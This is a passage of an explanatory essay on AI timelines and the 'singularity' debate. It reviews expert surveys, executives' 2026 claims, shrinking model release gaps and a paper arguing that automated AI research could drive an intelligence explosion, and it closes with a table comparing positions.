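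Most other survey questions are about when machines will match people, and leave open what happens afterwards. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at top venues. They gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. But when AI Impacts asked 774 of them when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind and reacted to the wording.

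In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas. A respondent could give that answer and still expect AGI soon from a new approach, though news reports often treat the result as skepticism about AGI itself.

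The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports more recent answers, from April and May 2026, by a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests). The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are late partly because the definition of AGI requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

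The same institute once misreported the answers to one of its questions. In 2025 it asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, in which years of research take days or weeks. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute published as a 23 percent chance of the scenario. It corrected the wording after readers objected. The two figures are different because a panellist who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" is also certain that the majority will not.

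METR (2025) asked about acceleration itself in a pilot study with the same institute. The study included only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, too few to represent any wider group.

Survey results depend as much on who is asked as on how the questions are worded. Machine-learning researchers know how AI works but have no special knowledge of economic growth or of how fast scientists can put a new tool to use. Specialists in AI forecasting have thought harder about the question, but many entered the field because they already expected dramatic change.

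### The public positions of 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk had been making the same claim since January, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of its "foothills". Altman gave a modest definition in a 2025 essay quoted by Shivam, where he described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from an AI that updates its own code entirely by itself.

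The shrinking gap between new models is one piece of evidence for their view. According to figures Shivam takes from Forbes, Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's next leading model followed after 186 days, and the one after that took only 73. In 2026 the average has been about 60. The gap between releases is close to the generation time that Ord wants researchers to track, but companies choose release dates and version numbers partly for marketing. The last drop, from 73 days to about 60, is also much smaller than the earlier ones, which would be expected if the gap were approaching a minimum.

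Clark uses "the singularity" to mean that AI greatly speeds up science and technology as a whole, so that people struggle to keep up. He cites AI's part in solving old mathematical problems, drugs largely designed by AI that are now in trials, and Anthropic's researchers, who now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's early years. These examples suggest that AI contributes to research, but they don't yet show that science as a whole is moving faster.

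The economic growth Clark describes is also milder than the word "singularity" suggests. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* reports an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is 9.4 percent a year over four years, less than half of the 20 percent that Nordhaus uses as his threshold.

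Chan and colleagues argue in their September paper that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. They reason that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of them. The paper has an unusually wide range of authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the neural networks behind current AI, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

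Progress then accelerates only if what the paper calls the returns to research effort are greater than 1. At 1, the growing workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If the value stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, research would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

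The paper acknowledges that much could slow or prevent an explosion. Nobody knows whether useful experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow. If they do, the limited data available suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible. Training runs can take three months or more. The paper also has no direct data on which research tasks will resist automation. It claims that an explosion is plausible enough to prepare for, which is much easier to defend than a predicted date.

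Later estimates have not narrowed the range much. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI taking over more research tasks and AI doing more work per unit of computing power on tasks it already does. An explosion needs both kinds of progress, because the work that AI cannot do limits the speed-up however efficient the AI becomes. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations with rates estimated from recent progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more confident. The title of a post it published in November, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), puts the intelligence explosion in 2027.

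Many who reject Altman's claim still take the singularity seriously. Stuart Russell of Berkeley doubts that even Altman believes it, since Altman has said AI could do a large part of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at Louisville, objects that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Bostrom sees "first stirrings" of self-improvement but thinks current AI lacks the ability to keep learning, so using it is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

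Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney deny that human and machine intelligence can be measured on a single scale, since AI far exceeds us at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Without such a scale, "human level" marks no particular point. The scientist Gary Marcus complains that the executives never define the term. *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Google researchers, accepts that an intelligence explosion may come but rejects the idea that it will consist of one mind improving itself. It argues that earlier intelligence explosions in human history were social and that the next will probably be too.

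The table compares these positions with the five premises.

| Position | Cheaper computing (premises 1–3) | Human-level machines and beyond (premise 4) | Rupture (premise 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | accepts | by 2029 | about 2045 |
| Altman and Musk | not part of their case | at least partly reached | has begun |
| Clark | not part of his case | AI already works at the frontier of science | has begun |
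| Chan and colleagues | past gains needed, future ones not | likely soon for AI research | possible, threshold not yet reached |
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia | no objection | effectively reached | dismisses the talk as "made up" |
| Russell, Yampolskiy and Bostrom | no objection | not yet reached | has not begun |
| Riemer and Peter | no objection | reject the single scale behind it | see no sign of it |
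| Walsh and Thorstad | Thorstad doubts lasting fast growth | accept it, Thorstad only for argument's sake | doubt runaway growth |
| Quiggin | accepts | undecided | leans against it |

Almost nobody on either side now bases their argument on the price of computation. An exception is *Has the singularity begun?*, from the Rational Optimist Society's newsletter, which also gives investment tips. It lists falling prices for AI, solar panels and DNA sequencing, and accepts something close to all five premises. It describes each trend as a long flat line followed by a "whoosh", which is how any exponential looks on a chart with a linear scale.
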